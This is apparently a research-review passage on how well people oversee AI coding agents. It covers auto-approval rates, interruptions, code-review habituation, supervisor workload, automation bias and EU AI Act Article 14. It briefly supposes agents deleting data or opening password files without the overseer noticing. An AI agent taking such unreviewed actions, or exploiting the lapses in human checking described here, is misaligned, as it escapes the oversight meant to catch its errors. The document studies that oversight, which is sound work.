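| Claude Code sessions with all actions approved automatically | About 20% (users with under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupts | 5% (users with about 10 sessions) | About 9% (experienced users) |
| Testers who rejected the dangerous command | About 17% (early in the session) | About 5% (after 50 or more requests) |
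| Reviews of agents' code that ended in approval | 30.1% (first half of a person's reviews) | 36.8% (second half) |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 (first tenth of a person's reviews) | 0.79 (last tenth) |

A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. All the agents in the table have since had more reliable successors, so the figures describe how people supervised the systems of that time.

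### Complacency or a change of method

Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests in Claude Code and suggests that many click without reading. But if only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, even a perfect supervisor would approve almost all of them. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, but they may do so because they want something different rather than because they noticed a danger.

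The experiment with paid testers is better evidence, because the right answer was to reject the command. It also handles the problem of rare failures, since each person saw only one and the sample was large enough to estimate how often people catch it. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so approving a dangerous command had no consequences for them. Some may have noticed the danger and approved the command because it was only a test. The fall from 17 to 5 percent also compares different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. The result comes from a product announcement for a feature that replaces most requests with an automated check, so Anthropic had an interest in showing that people check badly.

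Experienced users who approve everything automatically may have stopped paying attention or found a better way to supervise. Anthropic favours the second explanation because these users also interrupt more often. In its view, new users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) partly supports this view. It found that developers start overseeing an agent when they configure it and plan its work, and continue with later checks, so permission requests capture only some of their oversight.

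However, interruptions are weak evidence of vigilance. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, so some of the extra interruptions may only replace refusals. People also interrupt for other reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users gave missing technical information or corrections in 32 percent of cases, and in 17 percent they stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

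The experienced users may also have differed from the start. The figures on automatic approval cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study in mid-February had averaged about five a day. Beginners who had bad experiences with automatic approval may have given up long before that.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents, most of them Claude Code. Developers who gave agents more freedom tended to approve more actions without a close look, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as limiting what the agent could access. These answers count against Anthropic's explanation that experienced users have simply changed their method, because those who gave agents more freedom should then have taken more precautions elsewhere.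 However, the sample wasn't representative, and people may misjudge their own habits.

Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's finished code, 61 percent often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Approving an action without close review can be sensible if it only changes code that the developer will read later. It is riskier if the agent deletes data or opens a file of passwords, because the finished code may show no trace of either. Yet 21 percent of developers often let agents read sensitive files without close review.

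One workable standard is therefore whether the user can undo the action. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 percent of the actions agents take through its interface for software developers are irreversible. The estimate is rough because Claude classified the actions, but at that rate about four of every 500 actions can't be undone. By this standard, a user who studies those four and lets the rest through is supervising well, while one who approves all 500 without looking is complacent. Both would have a high approval rate, so the field data can't distinguish them. To tell them apart, researchers would have to plant a harmful command in people's ordinary work and record whether new and experienced users stop it by any means before it does damage.

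The tester experiment suggests that people lose little protection when they give up permission requests, because they reject few dangerous commands when asked. This result makes automatic approval easier to defend, but it doesn't show that experienced users have found a better safeguard.

### Approving code that agents write

Yu and colleagues think their reviewers became habituated, meaning that they inspected code less after approving similar code many times. Their main evidence is that comments fell as approvals rose, and fell most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most. They argue that if the reviewers had simply gained justified trust in the agents, they would have approved more but inspected just as closely.

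This argument is not convincing, because better code would also have produced more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality, and the agents received updates during the study. They also found that approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June. This makes it unlikely that reviewers had become more lenient about everything, but it is equally compatible with improving agents.

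*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same reviewers, tested whether their comments had become less informative. The measures included vocabulary variety, how often reviewers referred to specific parts of the code and how often they requested action. None declined steadily with experience. Reviewers who were commenting without much thought would probably have written vaguer comments, so this is some evidence against habituation.

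Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found a trend in the opposite direction. In mid-2025, more than half of accepted pull requests from agents had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14 percent, the same as for human-written code. Both trends can be real if projects began to require reviews while individual reviewers became quicker to approve.

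Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' code gets more independent review than human code if the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. That developer was the only person who examined the code in 40.1 percent of agents' pull requests, compared with 21.5 percent for human-written ones. A developer who wrote none of the code can look at it with fresh eyes, but has also decided what the agent should do and may share its misunderstanding of the task.

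*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from AI agents and found no recorded review for 61 percent. AI agents were the only reviewers of another 23 percent, so people left a recorded review on about 16 percent. People probably read more than that, because they can read code without leaving a comment. GitHub records also don't show how well reviewers understood the code.

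### Workload and awareness of what an agent is doing

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83 percent of developers said that agents reduced their workload, but 63 percent rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported both. Both can be true because an agent can take over hours of typing and leave the developer with less work, but work that is harder per minute, as Bainbridge expected of automation. The survey used new workload questions rather than the NASA Task Load Index, so nobody can compare the answers with scores from pilots or plant operators.

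Much of the difficulty seems to be maintaining situation awareness. The activities developers most often found very demanding were understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written (59 percent) and tracking changes across files, sessions or agents (58 percent). These activities resemble the understanding and perceiving parts of Endsley's definition, but the survey measured only how hard developers found them, not whether they succeeded.

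*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) combines several measures in an experiment on people working with a coding agent. Participants completed the Task Load Index after each task and rated how thoroughly they had evaluated the agent's suggestions and how confident they were in the result. Smart glasses recorded where they looked, and the software recorded when they ran the program, opened the instructions or used the available checks. Researchers can use such data to compare how thorough people say they were with what they did, and to see whether someone who missed an error had looked at the faulty code.

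The design doesn't include factual questions during the task, but SAGAT could easily be adapted to add them. A researcher could pause the agent, hide the screen and ask the supervisor which files the agent has changed, why the last test failed and what the agent will do next. The agent's log would contain the answers to most questions, except those about meaning.

### What carries over from older automation

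In the 1993 flight simulation, people caught nearly every failure when monitoring was their only task. That may not hold for AI advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that researchers have also found automation bias in people with a single task, possibly because the output was complex to verify. People can see at a glance that a gauge's pointer has moved, but checking a diagnosis can take almost as much work as making one. Giving people more time or fewer distractions may therefore help less than it did with gauges.

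The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with suggestions labelled as coming from AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The complacency questionnaires were meant to find links like the one between attitude and correction, but their early tests used far smaller samples.

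Fluent errors may also set language models apart from older automation, but this is less certain. Sánchez considers it plausible that confident, well-written text makes automation bias worse, but found no study that had tested this directly. The aid in the Berlin life-support simulation also presented its wrong diagnosis in the same form as its correct ones, and many people accepted it. Those people could have found the error by checking a short list of readings, which users of language models often don't have. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) adds that a language model gives advice on many subjects in the same voice, so people who don't know how to verify claims in a particular field have little basis for judging its advice.

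Without such a list, it is hard to say how much checking is enough. The square-root formula for the best interval between checks requires a failure rate, and a language model's failure rate varies by task and changes with each new version. In the Berlin experiments, people learned to watch for the particular errors they had seen. Someone who has learned which errors GPT-4o makes may therefore look for the same errors in its successor and miss different ones.

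GPT-4o's advice in the physician trial was wrong in half of the cases only because the researchers had altered it, and newer models are also more reliable than GPT-4o. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by roughly 29 points in the trial. If the effect were the same for a model that is wrong in 5 percent of cases, average accuracy would be about 1.4 points lower than with perfect advice. People may check a more reliable model less, but even if every wrong recommendation led to a wrong diagnosis, the average loss would be about 4.5 points. The trial is therefore a poor guide to the total harm from current models, although it does show that trained people miss errors they should be able to find.

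### What EU law requires of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override it and stop it. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants and AI in many medical devices, but not most coding agents.

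The article also names automation bias. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. The article does not specify how to measure this tendency or limit how many errors overseers may miss. A provider could therefore try to comply with a warning or a training course, without testing whether people catch the system's mistakes.

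The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Under that timetable, Article 14 does not yet bind providers in late 2026.

Being aware of a risk may not change how people check. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had spent 20 hours learning about language models and still did worse when the advice was wrong. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70 percent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. Knowing about problems probably didn't make them careless. Heavy users may hear of more problems and also approve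 more actions, although the difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. To find out whether its overseers were resisting automation bias, a provider would have to plant errors and count how many they caught.
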